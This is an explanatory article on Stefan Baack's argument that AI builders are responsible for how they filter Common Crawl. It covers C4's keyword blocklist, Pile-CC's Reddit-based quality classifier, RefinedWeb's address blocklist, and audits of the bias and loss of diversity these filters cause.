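# Stefan Baack on AI builders' responsibility for filtering Common Crawl

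## What Common Crawl provides and why Baack says it needs curation

Common Crawl is a US nonprofit, founded in 2007, that automatically copies web pages and gives the copies away. Its archive, also called Common Crawl, now holds more than ten petabytes of data. About once a month, the nonprofit adds a new dated collection of pages, called a crawl. According to Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), the latest crawl contains 2.20 billion pages from 34.2 million registered domains (a domain is a site's registered name, such as wikipedia.org).

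For most of its history, the archive served researchers in various fields. Since 2020 it has also become one of the main sources of text for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, these models learn to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across enormous amounts of text. Common Crawl suits pre-training because it is huge and free, but it also contains hate speech, pornography, duplicate pages and leftover menu text, so the people who train models filter it first. Stefan Baack published two texts in 2024 about how that filtering happens and who should be responsible for it.

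### Baack and his study

Baack completed a doctorate on data journalism and civic technology at the University of Groningen, then worked as a researcher at the Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit that owns the maker of the Firefox browser. He is now a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Amsterdam and, according to the Weizenbaum Institute's profile *Dr. Stefan Baack*, has been an associate researcher at that German institute since July 2026. Mozilla published the longer of his two texts, the report *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, in February 2024. He presented the shorter one, *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, in June 2024 at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

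Both texts draw on largely the same material. In mid-2023 Baack interviewed Common Crawl's director and its main crawl engineer for about 40 minutes each. The organisation had only three employees at the time, so he supplemented the interviews with its website, the engineer's slides, published interviews with the founder and former directors, and the public mailing list. He went through 376 mailing-list threads from January 2020 to October 2023, searched older ones by keyword, and kept eight for analysis.

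For the Mozilla report, Baack also reviewed 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023, checking the research paper behind each. At least 30, or 64 percent, had used a filtered version of Common Crawl in pre-training. The true number may be higher, because some AI builders (his term for the companies, laboratories and groups that train models) disclosed nothing about their data, including OpenAI for GPT-4 and Meta for Llama 2. Most builders used a version of the archive that someone else had already filtered.

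Common Crawl has estimated that it supplies 70 to 90 percent of the training tokens for nearly all large language models. That is a share of text, while Baack's 64 percent is a share of models, so the two figures don't strictly conflict. Baack's figure does have a published list of models behind it, but the list stops in 2023 and is no guide to the models of 2026.

The study's main limitation, which Baack puts first, is that he interviewed no AI builders. He judged their filtering from their published papers, which are better evidence of what builders did than of why they did it. One of his sharper remarks, in the press release Mozilla (2024) issued with the report, is that the care Common Crawl's data requires "is often lacking among AI builders". He inferred this from the documented filtering methods. The inference is plausible, but interviews might have revealed other reasons for those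 methods, such as a shortage of money or time.

### Why staff leave hate speech in

Gil Elbaz founded the nonprofit Common Crawl after four years at Google, which had bought his advertising company in 2003. He later said he had worried that Google's store of data would make it a "monopoly of innovation". He was explaining why he started Factual, a business selling location data, but Baack applies the remark to Common Crawl as well. Common Crawl similarly wrote in a 2011 blog post that Elbaz believed web crawl data should be open to anyone for "scientific research, technological advancement, and business innovation", but the post did not mention training AI models.

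Baack has good grounds for writing that Common Crawl was "never primarily about providing AI training data". Still, the archive is open to anyone, including AI builders, for any kind of innovation, and language researchers were already using it in the mid-2010s. The founding aim does explain the condition of the data.

Common Crawl's staff deliberately leave hate speech in the archive. The director gave the example of a researcher who needs those pages to measure how common hate speech is in a particular country. Common Crawl therefore leaves it "up to the downstream user to do content classification". Asked about Common Crawl's role in AI, the director also rejected removing pages from the archive to change what a language model does. Removal, the director said, belongs "at the point of use, not at the point of ingestion", which is when the crawler collects a page.

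A good argument for leaving the filtering to AI builders is that a builder can remove a page from its own dataset without removing it for Common Crawl's other users, such as hate speech researchers. The drawback is that every builder has to filter the data again or reuse someone else's filtering, and Baack's survey suggests that most of them reuse it.

Spam is the one exception to the policy. In 2011 Common Crawl was unsure whether to remove even spam, since anyone building a spam filter would need examples. It has since decided to avoid spam, partly because networks of junk pages that link to one another can trap the crawler and fill most of a crawl. Staff watch for these traps and intervene by hand.

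### How the crawler picks pages

Common Crawl leaves the content it archives alone, but it still has to choose which pages to fetch. Between 2013 and 2016 it relied mostly on lists of addresses that other organisations donated, notably the search engine startup blekko. Since 2017 it has chosen pages almost entirely by formula. It keeps a database of known web addresses, about 25 billion in August 2023, and ranks them mainly by a measure called harmonic centrality.

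Boldi and Vigna, in *Axioms for Centrality* (2013), define the measure for any network of linked items. For web domains it works like this. The distance from domain *y* to domain *x* is the smallest number of links a reader must follow to get from *y* to *x*. The harmonic centrality of *x* is the sum of 1/distance over every other domain:

H(*x*) = Σ 1/d(*y*, *x*), for all *y* other than *x*

In a hypothetical example, two domains can each be reached from seven others. Three domains link directly to the first and four are two links away, so its score is 3 + 4/2 = 5. One domain links directly to the second and six are two links away, so its score is 1 + 6/2 = 4. The first ranks higher even though the same number of domains lead to both.

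The harmonic sum uses fractions because a usable ranking of the web has to handle the many websites that have no path of links to many others. An older measure, closeness, is 1 divided by the sum of the distances, and would give these two domains 1/11 and 1/13. If there were an eighth domain from which no chain of links led to either, its distance would be infinite and both closeness scores would fall to zero. The eighth domain would add nothing to the harmonic sums, so those scores would stay at 5 and 4.

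Harmonic centrality also differs from PageRank, the measure associated with Google, in counting all domains alike. PageRank gives a link from an important page more weight than a link from an obscure one. According to its *cc webgraph statistics*, Common Crawl prefers harmonic centrality because spammers who build clusters of artificial links can inflate a PageRank score more easily.

Common Crawl calculates one score per domain and applies it to the domain's pages. A higher score makes a domain more likely to be included in a crawl and increases the number of its pages that the crawler collects. URLs that the crawler has never fetched, or not fetched recently, get extra points. Common Crawl then adjusts the cut-off score until the month's quota is full. The quota is partly a judgement about quality, since the director told Baack that a crawl ten times larger would include lower-ranked pages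 and collect "more junk". Common Crawl never copies a whole domain, so a crawl will contain some Wikipedia articles but not all of them.

The method doesn't require anyone to look at what a page says, so it fits with a policy of not curating. It still favours some writers over others, because a domain that few sites link to is unlikely to be selected however good its text is. Baack argues that this works against communities with little presence online. If the only link to a page is in a Facebook post, the crawler will not find the page at all.

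### What the crawls leave out

Common Crawl's engineer told Baack that the frequent claim that the archive contains the entire web is "absolutely not true". The organisation's own *Frequently Asked Questions* is inconsistent on this point, offering "a copy of the Internet" near the top and calling the dataset "a sample of the web" further down.

Common Crawl's crawls overlap heavily. In 2023, the crawler had already fetched about half the addresses in each crawl, in part because domains such as Wikipedia always score high. In the November 2026 crawl, the share was about 65 percent, and the other 767.9 million addresses were new. An AI builder who combines several crawls therefore gets fewer different pages than the crawls' combined total.

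Baack describes the content as mostly English. One cause is that the crawler runs from the United States, so sites that exist in several languages tend to serve it the English version. In a post announcing efforts to collect more languages, Common Crawl (2024) acknowledged that its data "has always been biased towards English content".

Some large sites completely block Common Crawl's crawler using robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner specifies where crawlers may go. Common Crawl obeys these instructions. Facebook has blocked most or all of its pages for years. The New York Times now does too, as one of a growing number of publishers trying to keep their work out of AI training.

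Nobody knows how much of the web Common Crawl misses, because nobody knows how large the web is. Common Crawl publishes counts of the pages, hosts and languages collected in each crawl, but as *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026) points out, these do not model what the crawler was sampling from. This is a harder problem for AI builders than hate speech, because even an excellent filter cannot add the languages and communities that the crawler missed.

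### Two figures for GPT-3

The best-known example of Common Crawl's importance is GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020 and later adapted to make ChatGPT. Baack writes that more than 80 percent of GPT-3's tokens came from Common Crawl, and Common Crawl's homepage briefly gave the share as 82 percent in 2023. OpenAI's paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, supports that figure but also contains a lower one.

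OpenAI collected 499 billion tokens for GPT-3, of which 410 billion, or 82 percent, came from filtered Common Crawl. In training, it drew more heavily, relative to their size, on the sources it considered better, which lowered Common Crawl's share to 60 percent. Training ran for 300 billion tokens, so about 180 billion came from Common Crawl, less than half of what OpenAI had collected from it. Wikipedia supplied only 3 billion tokens, and the model went through them more than three times. The 60 percent share is the better guide to Common Crawl's influence on the model, and it is still far larger than that of any other source.

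Before training GPT-3 on Common Crawl, OpenAI filtered 45 terabytes of compressed text from crawls of 2016 to 2019 down to 570 gigabytes, a little over 1 percent. It kept documents that resembled reference texts it considered good, and removed near-duplicates. In its paper, OpenAI explained that Common Crawl text with little or no filtering was usually worse than text from more carefully curated collections.

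### The argument in steps

Baack does not set out his argument as a numbered chain. Assembled from both texts, it runs as follows.

1. *Common Crawl deliberately leaves its archive uncurated.* This is a fact about the organisation's policy, and the director confirmed it. It holds for the content of pages. Ranking domains by their links and steering the crawler away from spam are choices too, which is why Baack denies that the archive is neutral.

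2. *Nobody trains a model on the raw archive.* This is a factual claim as well, and Baack makes it without qualification. The published record bears him out, though *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) has the more careful wording that builders "generally" use a filtered version. Where a company discloses nothing about its data, outsiders cannot check.

3. *So somebody has to filter it.* This follows as a practical matter for as long as Common Crawl keeps to its policy. It leaves open who that somebody should be.

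4. *Filtering shapes what models learn.* In outline this is a fact that is hard to dispute, since a model learns nothing from a page that it never gets. How much a particular filter changes a finished model is much less certain. Baack ran no training experiments, and he asks for better ways to measure the effect of individual datasets.

5. *So those who filter, or who choose a filtered version, must answer for the choice.* This is a moral claim, and the facts about crawling and filtering do not produce it unaided. It needs a further premise, roughly that people who make a decision with consequences for others, and who could have decided differently, owe those others an account of it.

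The premise looks reasonable, but it also applies to builders who don't write the filters themselves. A small laboratory might download C4, a filtered version of Common Crawl that Google made in 2019, and train on it unchanged. Even if the laboratory says it relied on Google, Baack argues that picking C4 was itself a decision. He says builders who use other people's versions should choose them based on how carefully the filtering was done and documented.

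The same premise applies to Common Crawl. Its staff decide how to rank domains, and they know that AI builders have become their main users. Baack accepts this and calls the responsibility "shared". He and the director have similar views of the builders' part, because the director's position that removal belongs at the point of use assigns that work to AI builders. They disagree about how much Common Crawl itself should do.

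## C4 and the keyword blocklist

C4 ("Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus") is one of the filtered versions of Common Crawl that AI builders reuse most, so it is a good first test of Baack's argument. A team at Google made it to train T5, a language model that takes text as input and produces text as output for every task, from translation to summarising news. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues set out the filtering rules in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) and released the dataset.

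The team that built C4 started with the text of a single crawl from April 2019. Most of it was not ordinary prose, so they wrote simple rules to clean it.

### How Google built C4

Raffel and colleagues listed their rules but not the order in which the rules ran. The order is in the build script, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets and models, keeps a copy of the script. It first cleans each page (steps 1 to 3 below), then removes duplicates, and finally checks the language.

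1. *Lines.* The script keeps a line only if it has at least three words and ends in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark. It also drops any line with the word "Javascript", because many pages carry a warning to switch Javascript on.
2. *Pages.* It discards pages with fewer than five sentences, pages with the placeholder text "lorem ipsum", and pages with a curly bracket, which is common in computer code and rare in prose.
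3. *Blocklist.* It discards every page that contains any word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words". One occurrence is enough.
4. *Duplicates.* Where the same run of three sentences turns up more than once in the dataset, it keeps one copy.
5. *Language.* A program called langdetect estimates how likely each page is to be in English, and the script keeps pages that score at least 0.99.

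About 750 gigabytes of text remained. To check whether the filtering helped, Google trained the same model on C4 and on a version with only the language check. The model trained on the less filtered version did worse on all seven measures. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, it scored 68.04, compared with 71.36 for the model trained on C4. On English-to-German translation the gap was small, 26.55 against 26.98. But the team switched off all the other rules together, so the experiment doesn't separate the blocklist's effect from theirs, and removing menus and duplicates might account for the whole gain.

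### A list made for autocomplete

The blocklist comes from Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012), which the stock-photo company put online for anyone to use or extend. Shutterstock needed it to keep embarrassing words out of its search suggestions and recommendations. The company's test for including a word was "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" It admitted that the answer was subjective and varied between cultures.

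The list is mostly sexual vocabulary, including plain words such as "sex" and "porn", with some racial and homophobic slurs. It is sensible for autocomplete, because if Shutterstock blocks a harmless word, a customer only has to type it in full. When Google applied the same list to web pages, a single harmless match removed the whole page, regardless of its length or other content.

Google's reason for removing offensive language was also narrower than the one Baack has in mind. Raffel and colleagues grouped it with placeholder text and source code, as content "unlikely to be helpful for any of the tasks we consider". They were cleaning data for an experiment and did not present the list as a way of making a model fair or safe. Baack argues that many other builders then trained on C4 for purposes the list was even less suited to.

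Baack objects that the keyword blocklist, which is aimed at pornography, also removes innocuous pages from LGBTQIA+ communities. He also argues that the popular filtered versions of Common Crawl, including C4, still contain a lot of harmful material, since hate speech and abuse need not involve sexual words. He writes that the difficulty of deciding what counts as harmful "does not justify minimal effort".

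### What the blocklist removed

Baack relies on an audit by Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, for the first complaint. They rebuilt C4 in three versions: one with only the language check, one with every rule except the blocklist, and C4 itself. Comparing the last two isolates the effect of the blocklist.

| Version | Pages | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Language check only | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
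| All rules except the blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion |
| C4 | 365 million | 156 billion |

The blocklist removed about 30 million pages, which made up 7.6 percent of the pages but 21 percent of the tokens. The removed pages were on average more than three times as long as those that stayed. This is to be expected, because a single listed word was enough to remove a page, and longer pages are more likely to contain one.

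Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 of the pages the blocklist removed and had a program sort them into 50 groups by vocabulary. Sixteen groups, holding 31 percent of the sampled pages, were largely sexual. The groups holding the other 69 percent included some that consisted of hate speech and others that dealt with medicine, law, politics, religion or infant care. Although the list was aimed mainly at pornography, most of the pages it removed were about something else.

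The audit then turned to 22 patterns of words for gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. For each one the team calculated its pointwise mutual information with removal:

PMI = log [ P(term and removal) / (P(term) × P(removal)) ]

The result is zero if the blocklist removes pages with the term at the same rate as pages overall, and positive if it removes them more often. Words for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", scored higher than words for race or ethnicity.

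A high score doesn't show that the removals were mistakes, so the team also read a random sample of 50 removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and "gay". They found that 22 percent of the "lesbian" pages and 36 percent of the "gay" pages were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. This supports Baack, but most pages in this small sample were the kind the list was meant to catch.

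The differences between dialects were larger. Dodge and colleagues used a model trained on 60 million tweets, with locations matched to US census data, to assign each page to its most likely variety of English. They estimated that the blocklist removed 42 percent of pages in African American English and 32 percent in Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2 percent in White-aligned English and 7.2 percent in the remaining category. The model labelled the style of writing rather than the author, and tweets are not much like web pages. The team also did not count how many of the removed pages in each dialect were harmless. Part of the gap may come from a reclaimed slur on the list, which the team describes elsewhere as less offensive when a Black speaker uses it than when a white speaker does.

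The blocklist is not the main reason C4 has so little African American English. Pages in the dialect make up 0.07 percent of the dataset. If the list removed 42 percent of the dialect's pages that were there before filtering, restoring them all would raise the share only to about 0.11 percent. The rest of the shortage must come from the crawl, Google's other rules, or the model's failure to detect the dialect.

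### What stayed in

The audit also found text that Google presumably didn't want. The website that supplied the most tokens to C4 was Google's own patent search, patents.google.com, which machine-translates foreign patents into English. Just over a tenth of the roughly 90,000 patents in C4 came from offices that require another language, chiefly Japan's. That is an upper limit on the machine-translated share, since some offices also accept translations from the applicant. For some of the older patents, software had extracted the text from scanned paper before the translation, and both steps added errors. Patents consist of long punctuated sentences without swear words, so none of Google's rules would remove them.

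The poor translations are only a nuisance, and they affect fewer than 10,000 of 365 million pages. The audit also found a less visible example of harmful text, which is Baack's concern. In C4 paragraphs that mention "Jewish", 73.2 percent of the emotionally charged words were positive, compared with 65.7 percent in paragraphs that mention "Arab". A question-answering model built on T5 showed a bias in the same direction when it had to choose between people of different ethnicities. Dodge and colleagues did not establish that the pattern in C4 caused the model's bias. A blocklist could not have detected that pattern, because it appears only across millions of ordinary sentences, few of which would look objectionable alone.

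Two of their recommendations bear directly on Baack's argument. The first was to stop using blocklists on web data, because whether a word is offensive depends on who is using it and where. The second was that anyone who makes a dataset from web data should document the metadata (such as which websites the text came from), the included data and the excluded data. Asking for documentation of the excluded data is unusual. Someone who downloads C4 can search the text it contains, but can't tell that the script removed an article on same-sex marriage.

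Others could recreate the missing pages with Google's published code, but running it cost thousands of dollars. Since the 2021 audit, the Allen Institute for AI, where several of the auditors worked, has offered a free copy of C4 without the blocklist but with its other filters. This strengthens Baack's case against builders who adopt C4 unchanged, because his argument assumes that they could have chosen differently.

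### How a small error rate can hide a large one

Both of Baack's complaints can be true of a filter that looks accurate overall. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 pages, of which 2,000 are harmful, and 1,000 of the harmless pages come from one community whose everyday vocabulary overlaps with the blocklist.

| | Pages | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2,000 | 1,200 | 60% |
| Harmless, from the community | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
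| Harmless, from everyone else | 97,000 | 2,640 | 2.7% |
| Total | 100,000 | 4,140 | 4.1% |

The list catches most of the harmful pages, though it misses 800, and wrongly removes only 3 percent of the harmless ones. But harmless pages are so much more common that they make up 2,940 of the 4,140 removals, or 71 percent. The community loses 30 percent of its harmless pages, eleven times the rate for everyone else. Readers can't see this from the overall figure of 3 percent because the community is so small.

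A builder could be satisfied with the same table, since the blocklist cut the harmful share of the dataset from 2 percent to 0.8 percent while removing a few thousand of the 100,000 pages. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad the harmful pages are and how much the model needs the community's text. The builder can't weigh these two things without separate counts for each group.

### The 2026 audit

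Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) compare C4's list with other filters in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*. They took 102,727 English documents from a 2024 crawl and picked out sentences that mention a gender or a region of origin. They ran four pre-training filters on them: C4's list (which they call SHUTTERSTOCK), a second list of slurs, and two classifiers trained to recognise toxic or abusive language. They also ran three guardrails, models that screen a chatbot's inputs or outputs while people are using it.

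C4's list flagged 76.8 percent of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5 percent of those mentioning cisgender people. It also flagged 61.4 percent of the sentences mentioning women, compared with 47.3 percent of those mentioning men. All three guardrails showed the same two differences. The slur list flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones, because it contains no vocabulary specific to transgender people.

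Stranisci and colleagues describe these percentages as coming from the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged. The 76.8 percent for transgender people is therefore the C4 list's share of the flagged sentences about them, not of all sentences about them, and it depends on what the other three filters caught. Suppose the list flags both groups at the same rate, 50 of every 1,000 sentences, and the other filters add 15 about transgender people and 53 about cisgender people. The list's share would then be 77 percent for transgender people and 49 percent for cisgender people, which is almost exactly the published gap.

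If at least one filter flagged each sentence, the four filters' published rates for any group should add up to at least 100 percent. For cisgender mentions they add up to only 77.3 percent, so either the sentences or the thresholds must differ from the description. The gap between the two groups is in the same direction as the 2021 findings on sexual orientation, but its size is not a reliable measure of how unevenly the list treats the groups.

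Flag rates also don't show whether the flagged sentences deserved removal, so two linguistics students read 500 sentences and decided which they would remove. They would have kept 88.5 percent of the sentences the filters flagged and 91.3 percent of those the guardrails flagged. For example, they would have kept a flagged sentence praising a drag queen character apparently modelled on the activist Sylvia Rivera.

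The 88.5 percent can't be read as an error rate for C4's list, because it pools four filters. The researchers also deliberately chose extra sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed, so clear cases are scarcer in the sample than on the web. And C4's rule acts on whole pages, where an innocent sentence may sit next to pornography. The students agreed on 85 percent of the sentences, but two people who usually answer "keep" will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was a moderate 0.46. The exercise does show that human readers often reject a filter's decision once they see the words in context.

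The audit also partly supports Baack's second complaint. Each guardrail classified some of the 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged as unsafe, with counts ranging from 3,921 to 10,800. Many were classified this way for reasons the filters were not built to detect, such as privacy or illegal activity. An advertisement for cannabis sweets passed all four filters. But the students disagreed with the guardrails even more often than with the filters, so these counts are a poor estimate of how much harmful text gets through.

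### A better job for a blocklist

Blocklists do have advantages. Looking up words takes very little computing power, even across billions of pages, and anyone can read the list and find which word got a page removed. Dodge and colleagues could measure the harm done by C4's list because Google had named the list and they could turn the filter off. Baack credits C4 for this openness and contrasts it with leading AI companies' secrecy about their data.

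A builder can keep most of these advantages by using the list to decide which pages need a closer look. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* to try to keep knowledge useful for biological weapons out of a language model. They had an AI model extract key terms from a collection of hazardous biology papers, then searched the training documents for those terms. They kept documents with fewer than two of the terms, more than 90 percent of the total, without further checks. They ran the rest through a small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, to separate hazardous biology from ordinary biology.

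O'Brien and colleagues tested the re-check in the late stage of training, which uses a smaller, more carefully chosen set of documents. The list alone removed 9.36 percent of these documents. When the classifier re-checked the documents the list had flagged, removals fell to 4.96 percent, so nearly half of the flagged documents were kept. The whole filtering process used less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training. In tests, the filtered models showed much less knowledge of the hazardous topics, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

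Hazardous biology is probably easier to filter than offensive language, since experts can agree on which laboratory techniques are dangerous more readily than people agree on what is obscene. Re-checking the pages the list flagged addresses only one of Baack's complaints. In the invented example above, a perfect classifier would check only 4,140 pages and restore all 2,940 harmless ones, but it would not check the 800 harmful pages that the list had missed.

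Classifiers also flag text about some groups more often than others. In the 2026 audit, one of the two classifiers treated mentions of transgender and cisgender people about equally, but it flagged 50.9 percent of sentences about people questioning their gender, compared with 23.5 percent of sentences about men. A builder who replaced C4's rule with a list and that classifier would still need to measure how much text about each group the filter removes.

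## Pile-CC, RefinedWeb and the question of what counts as quality

C4 and Pile-CC were the versions of Common Crawl that builders reused most in Baack's survey. C4 uses a blocklist to remove pages that contain certain words, while Pile-CC uses a quality classifier, a small model that scores pages by their similarity to a reference text. Which pages are kept depends on the builder's choice of reference text and minimum score, and Baack objects to both choices.

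### How EleutherAI made Pile-CC

Pile-CC is the largest of the 22 parts of the Pile, an English training dataset from the nonprofit AI research lab EleutherAI. In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) explain how they made Pile-CC.

The Pile-CC team started from Common Crawl's raw copies of web pages. Common Crawl also supplies extracted text, but that text is full of menus and footers, so the team did its own extraction with a program called jusText. Because jusText works less well in other languages than in English, and cannot handle Chinese or Japanese at all, the team kept only pages that were mostly in English.

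EleutherAI then applied a quality classifier, which it had trained to tell pages in OpenWebText2 from ordinary Common Crawl pages by their words and short word sequences. OpenWebText2, another part of the Pile, holds 17 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to by April 2020. Baack describes these as links with at least three upvotes, but EleutherAI applied that threshold to the combined score of all posts sharing a link, with downvotes subtracted. "Quality" in Pile-CC therefore means similarity to pages that Reddit users shared and voted for.

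### What moving the threshold does

The simplest filter would keep every page above a fixed score. EleutherAI instead copied a softer method from GPT-3, which draws a new cut-off at random for each page. The program draws a number τ from a Pareto distribution starting at zero, which produces many small numbers and a few large ones. It keeps the page if

τ > 1 − score

The setting α controls how strict the filter is. The chance that τ exceeds any number *x* is 1/(1 + *x*)^α, so the chance that the filter keeps a page is 1/(2 − score)^α. It always keeps a page with a score of 1. It keeps a page with a score of 0 half the time when α is 1, and one time in eight when α is 3.

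Suppose a crawl has 1,000 pages: 100 that closely resemble the reference, 300 that partly resemble it and 600 that don't resemble it at all. On average, this many would survive:

| Score | Pages | α = 1 | α = 3 | α = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 91 | 75 | 42 |
| 0.5 | 300 | 200 | 89 | 8 |
| 0 | 600 | 300 | 75 | 1 |
| Total | 1,000 | 591 | 239 | 51 |

A stricter setting removes pages of every kind, but it increases the closest matches' share of the remaining pages, from 15 percent when α is 1 to 31 percent when it is 3 and 82 percent when it is 9. The invented totals are close to those of EleutherAI's filter, which kept 58.9, 23.9 and 6.0 percent of pages at these settings.

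EleutherAI set α, the filtering threshold for Pile-CC, to 3 in order to, as Baack notes, "filter our subset of CC to the size we needed". The team had processed only 22 of the 3,679 chunks into which it had divided the archive. It could have reached the same size by processing more chunks and filtering harder, or fewer and filtering more gently, so the threshold doesn't reflect a judgement about how good a page must be.

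The filter is also less strict than the classifiers Baack describes in general terms, which keep only pages similar to the reference. In the example, 75 of the 239 pages kept at EleutherAI's setting have a score of zero.

### Whose votes define quality

Baack points out that Reddit's users are mostly male and white and do not represent any population. Reddit also struggled for years to moderate toxic communities, and he thinks some of their links likely ended up in OpenWebText2. The suspicion is reasonable, because a small community could easily give a link three points by itself, but he doesn't count such links or show that there were enough of them to affect the classifier.

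The two objections concern different harms. Toxic pages in the reference dataset could raise the scores of similar pages and let more harmful text through. Good pages on subjects or in styles that a narrow group of voters seldom shares could receive lower scores. Checking the finished dataset for hate speech would not reveal this second problem.

GPT-3's training data shares this weakness with Pile-CC. OpenAI's filter also used Reddit-linked pages as a reference, but alongside Wikipedia and books, whereas EleutherAI used only the Reddit-linked pages. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) describes a reconstruction of OpenAI's filter with equal samples of all three sources.

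A study of queer slang provides some evidence of the second kind of damage. Researchers collected 3,405 sentences containing such slang, all of which human annotators had judged harmless. They scored the sentences with the quality and toxicity filters of Dolma, another large training dataset, and measured in bits per byte how well a model trained on Dolma predicted them. The model tended to predict slang terms better when their sentences had higher quality scores. Toxicity scores had no significant relationship with prediction.

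This suggests that quality filters may do more than toxicity filters to keep queer slang out of training data, which is unexpected given Baack's criticism of blocklists. But this is only a correlation. The researchers did not train a second model without the quality filter, and unusual sentences might score badly on the filter and also be hard for a model to predict, regardless of its training data. Dolma's filter also differs from the one EleutherAI used.

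Baack is less critical of EleutherAI than of the builders who reused its work. He stresses that the lab makes no products for the public and has done pioneering work on transparency. Many others, he says, used Pile-CC "without engaging with the problematic aspects of the filtering methods". However, a builder could have examined the filter without writing about it.

The mismatch of purpose is smaller for Pile-CC than for C4's blocklist, because EleutherAI intended the Pile for training general-purpose models. But EleutherAI also published the filter's reference dataset and setting, the share of pages kept and the code, so a builder who reused Pile-CC could hardly say that the information was unavailable.

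### Filtering too hard

Baack's third objection is that a strict classifier may select pages that look like good text rather than pages that are good. His evidence comes from Leo Gao, who led the Pile project and tested the same type of filter later that year. For *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, Gao (2021) made six 40-gigabyte training sets from Common Crawl, with α ranging from 1 to 8. He trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) on each set and tested the models on 13 language tasks.

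Average accuracy rose at first as the filter got stricter, then fell. On almost every task, the model trained on the most heavily filtered data was not the best. The best setting differed between tasks, and a few tasks showed no clear trend. Gao explains this with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. Similarity to pages linked from Reddit helps identify quality while the filter is removing obvious rubbish, but beyond some point it mostly separates one kind of decent text from another.

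Gao tested this explanation by training another classifier to tell books from Reddit-linked pages. If the quality filter were selecting good writing, book-like pages should have become more common as it got stricter. Their share stayed roughly level until the filter was discarding about 60 percent of pages, then dropped sharply. Pages resembling medical abstracts began to disappear even earlier. Pile-CC's setting discards 76 percent, so it probably removed some book-like text, and GPT-3's filter was much stricter.

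The Pile team had already seen a sign of the same problem in CC-100, a version of Common Crawl filtered by likeness to Wikipedia. A model trained on CC-100 was worse at predicting the Pile's mixture of text than a model trained on raw English text from Common Crawl (1.33 bits per byte against 1.13, where lower is better). But the CC-100 model did better on two standard language tests, with an accuracy of 49.7 percent against 43.8 percent on one of them. Which dataset is better therefore depends on the test. Gao and colleagues advised future builders to filter Common Crawl in a way that preserves its diversity.

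Builders can apply a quality classifier less strictly. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which presents a dataset of public domain and openly licensed text, describes filtering web pages with a classifier set to "an extremely low threshold", just to remove noisy text. That should avoid most of the narrowing that Gao found, although the choice of reference text still affects which pages count as noise.

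### RefinedWeb's list of addresses

The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi, published RefinedWeb in 2023. Like Pile-CC, it consists of filtered Common Crawl text, but the institute used no quality classifier. According to Baack, the institute removed unwanted content by checking web addresses against a blocklist of 4.6 million, maintained by the University of Toulouse, and by scoring addresses on the keywords in them. Other rules applied to the text itself.

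Baack calls RefinedWeb's filtering more nuanced than earlier filtering and uses it as his example of a builder making a greater effort. Its advantage over C4's method is that an article about sexual health can use whatever words it needs, as long as its address passes both checks. RefinedWeb's makers say that their approach avoids some of the harm that classifiers and simple blocklists do to minorities. Baack wants someone independent to test that claim.

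Baack still calls RefinedWeb "far from perfect". The institute filtered only for adult content, so racist or misogynist pages could stay. It did not discuss the gaps in Common Crawl's coverage or how they might affect a model. It also did not examine the biases of the university's list, a serious omission because the list was mainly meant to control internet use in schools. A school can have good reasons to block a site that a training dataset should include. Google's reuse of Shutterstock's list had the same problem.

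RefinedWeb's rules filter heavily even without a quality classifier. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, applied a reconstruction of them to a sample of Common Crawl and kept 13 percent of the text. Much of the loss came from the restriction to English, which on its own left 28.2 percent. Adding deduplication and a quality classifier, as in the newer DCLM-Baseline dataset, left only 2.1 percent.

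### Training on everything

Mohri and colleagues tested whether a builder with enough computing power needs to filter at all. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it, including the two just described. They trained models of several sizes on each version and on the unfiltered sample, often going through the same text many times.

They judged the models mainly by loss, the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss is better. The test text came from three cleaned or specially written datasets, one of which was C4. If anything, this choice should have favoured the models trained on filtered text.

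The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did worse on the unfiltered sample than on four of the five filtered versions, and more training looked unlikely to close the gap. From 330 million parameters upwards, models trained long enough on the unfiltered sample did better than those trained on any of the filtered versions. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a model of 1 billion parameters trained on the unfiltered sample. That is equivalent to giving the correct token a probability of about 3.4 percent each time. Random guessing would have a loss of about 10.8.

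The researchers then increased the sample to up to 10 billion tokens and the models to up to 7 billion parameters, comparing unfiltered text with RefinedWeb alone. With larger samples, models needed much more training before they did better with unfiltered text than with RefinedWeb. A model of 1 billion parameters needed about one pass through the 670 million tokens, but about ten passes through the 10 billion.

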